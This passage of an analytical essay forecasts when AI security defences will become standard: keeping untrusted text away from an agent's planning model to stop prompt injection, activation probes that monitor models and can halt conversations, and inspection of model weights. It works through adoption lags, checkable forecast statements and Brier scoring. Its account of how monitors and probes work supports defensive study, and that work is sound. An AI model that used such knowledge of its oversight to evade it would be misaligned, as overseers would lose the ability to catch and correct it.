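| First proposal to keep untrusted text away from the planning model, 2023 | 2034 | 2040 | 2046 |

The lags measure how long a technology takes to spread, so the forecast should start from a defence. The last row does this, starting from Willison's proposal to divide the work between two models. The middle row is wrong because it starts from the discovery of an attack. The two rows differ by only a year here, but for memory errors the same mistake would have added about 25 years.

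Probes reached Google's products by January 2026, a year before the earliest date in the table. Google has its own interpretability researchers and controls the software that runs its models, so its decision was little evidence of what companies without either would do. Probes became standard among the five leading American developers only when Anthropic and OpenAI were using them too, bringing the total to three. That was still in 2026, seven years earlier than the average lag suggests.

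Companies that run open-weight models themselves are further behind. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, explains that most tools for reading activations are built for research and do not work inside the software that serves models to customers. That software saves time by processing many conversations at once. One step might handle 300 tokens from one user's long prompt and one new token for each of 40 other users. The model then produces 340 lists of activations at each layer, and the mixture changes at the next step. Another program has to match each list to its user before a probe can stop the right conversation.

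Khatri's tool does this for vLLM, a popular open-source serving program. But its first version supports only one minor release of vLLM and comes without trained probes. If the operator makes vLLM wait for a probe's result, every conversation in the batch has to wait. Khatri's company makes the tool, so it has an interest in stressing the gap, but these limits also make the tool less appealing.

The same practice can therefore be standard for one group of producers in 2026 and still be years away for another. A forecast of 2033 was much too late for the leading developers of hosted models, but it could be about right for companies that serve open models.

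### Adjust for AI's effect on the pace

AI can now do some of the work that used to make new defences slow to develop. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search for better probe designs. It started from an existing design and found one that beat the older probes. They also had early success using it to look for attacks. The proofs that Claude wrote for 123 software libraries are stronger evidence of faster development.

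Institutions have not sped up as much. At least one maker of sandboxes for AI-written code took more than a year to adopt fixes that already existed, and the EU allowed about three years between adopting its Cyber Resilience Act and applying it in full. Faster research would not have shortened either delay.

In Redwine and Riddle's average of 17 years, research and development took about 9.5 years, and making the technology widely available took the other 7.5. Suppose that AI changes the pace from the end of 2026, when the proposal to separate planning from untrusted text is about three years old. At the old pace, the proposal would have roughly 6.5 years of research and development left.

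| Assumption from the end of 2026 | Calculation | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2026 + 6.5 + 7.5 | 2040 |
| Research is four times as fast | 2026 + 1.6 + 7.5 | 2035 |
| Research takes no time at all | 2026 + 0 + 7.5 | 2033 or 2034 |
| Research is four times as fast and adoption twice as fast | 2026 + 1.6 + 3.75 | 2031 |

The factors of four and two are only illustrations, but the third row shows that even unlimited research speed would save at most 6.5 years if adoption took as long as before. Forecasters should therefore put at least as much effort into estimating how fast people will adopt a defence as how fast AI will improve it.

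Adoption could take much less than 7.5 years for hosted models, because only three companies have to act. The 7.5-year figure is more plausible for businesses that build their own agents, since each has to change its own programs.

More research does not always bring a solution closer. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini describes a chart of how accurately the best image classifiers performed under attack. Accuracy rose steadily until 2020, and if that trend had continued, it would have reached about 90% by the time he spoke. Instead, progress levelled off over the next four years, even though researchers had written about 9,000 papers on the subject in a decade. AI could make such research much faster and still not find a defence that works.

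Armstrong and Green advise forecasters to assume that an uncertain trend will weaken. In ten comparisons, doing so cut errors by an average of almost 5% and made large errors less likely. The gain is small, but it is a reason not to assume that AI will keep improving at its fastest recent rate until a defence is finished.

### Write statements that someone can check

"AI security will reach the inspection stage by 2030" sounds like a forecast, but two people could read the same evidence in 2030 and disagree about whether it came true. A better version is:

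> By 31 December 2028, at least two of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, SpaceXAI and Meta will have said publicly that they cancelled, delayed or retrained a model before its general release because of a finding from its weights or activations.

This names the companies, the date, the kind of evidence and the actions that count. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra would not count because it followed tests of behaviour. The discovery that Claude Opus 4.6 had been representing users as Russian speakers is harder to classify, because it would count only if Anthropic said the discovery led it to retrain the model before release. Forecasters should settle such cases in advance and ask someone else to judge the outcome.

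A company might delay a model because of an inspection finding and never say so, in which case the forecast would fail even though inspection had mattered. Because the forecast relies on public evidence, a forecaster should allow for this by choosing a lower probability.

Statements about what companies do are easier to check than statements about how secure their models are. Carlini said he could test a defence for an image classifier in two days, but he thought nobody knew how to do the same for a language model. Schneier's prediction that attacks on machine-learning products would not remain the norm is hard to score because he gave no date.

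Several statements together can test different parts of the three-stage claim:

| Statement | Deadline | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of the five developers report live monitoring of agents in all their hacking tests | End of 2028 | Whether the second stage is catching up |
| At least two report that inspection changed a release, as defined above | End of 2028 | Whether the third stage is getting deeper |
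| At least two stop using text classifiers against misuse and keep probes | End of 2029 | Whether inspection replaces monitoring |
| vLLM's standard version lets a probe stop a conversation | End of 2029 | Whether probes spread beyond the leading developers |
| A published defence keeps prompt injections below 1% for three years in an open contest | End of 2031 | Whether AI is following cryptography or spam |

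The statement about text classifiers deserves a low probability. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that a probe and a text classifier were less likely to make the same mistakes than two text classifiers, so developers have a reason to keep both kinds.

### A worked forecast

One possible forecast is that by the end of 2030, at least three of the five developers will use ordinary code by default to stop strangers' text from changing their general-purpose agents' plans. This defence was first proposed in 2023, so it would have seven years to become standard.

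The forecaster chooses five software defences and rates their similarity to the new one from 0 to 10. These ratings are invented to show the method:

| Earlier defence | Similarity | Reason for the rating | Lag in years | Standard within seven? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameterised queries | 8 | They also separate commands from untrusted text | 22 | No |
| Confinement of single applications | 6 | It also takes abilities away from programs | 20 | No |
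| Coarse control-flow integrity | 5 | It also restricts what a program does next | 10 | No |
| Stack canaries | 4 | One large producer could turn them on | 6 | Yes |
| Endpoint detection and response | 2 | It also acts on a running system | 7 | Yes |

The probability is the total similarity of the cases that became standard in time, divided by the total for all five:

```
p = (4 + 2) / (8 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 2) = 6 / 25 = 0.24
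```

The result is sensitive to small choices. Raising the rating for stack canaries from 4 to 8 would increase it to 34%. If endpoint detection had taken eight years instead of seven, which is well within the uncertainty of its dates, the result would fall to 16%. A forecaster should try several reasonable sets of ratings, and preferably ask other people for theirs before showing them the result.

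The forecaster next combines the 24% with the 15% for all 27 software practices, which gives about 20%. The forecaster might then raise this to 30%, because only three companies have to act and AI may speed up the research. Going much higher would be hard to justify while these designs still prevent general-purpose agents from doing some of the work their customers want.

After the deadline, anyone can calculate the forecast's Brier score:

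```
score = (p - o)²
```

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The best score is 0 and the worst is 1. A forecast of 30% scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if the developers do not adopt the defence and (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if they do. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25 either way.

One score says little about a forecaster's skill, because events with a 30% chance often happen. Scores from many forecasts can show whether a particular adjustment helped. Suppose one forecaster gives ten statements a 30% chance each, and another ignores AI's effect on the pace and gives them 15%:

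| Statements that come true | Average score for 30% | Average score for 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

The adjustment for AI improves the score if three statements come true and worsens it if only one does. Ten statements about AI are also weaker evidence than ten unrelated ones, because an unexpected jump or slowdown in AI progress could affect them all at once.

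### Common errors

- Using stages too vague to date. In January 2026, someone could have pointed to Google's probes and said that the third stage had arrived, while someone else could have said that it had not begun because nobody could explain how a large model worked.
- Choosing a single history. In the worked example, parameterised queries alone would give a probability of 0%, and stack canaries alone would give 100%. Armstrong and Green warn against confusing their method with the common habit of picking an analogy to justify a decision someone already prefers.
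- Treating an invention date as an adoption date. The publication of CaMeL in 2025, for example, does not mean that agents have had its protection since then.
- Giving too narrow a range. Nikolopoulos and colleagues asked experts for ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right answer. Among those who used no particular method, the ranges contained it only 38% of the time.
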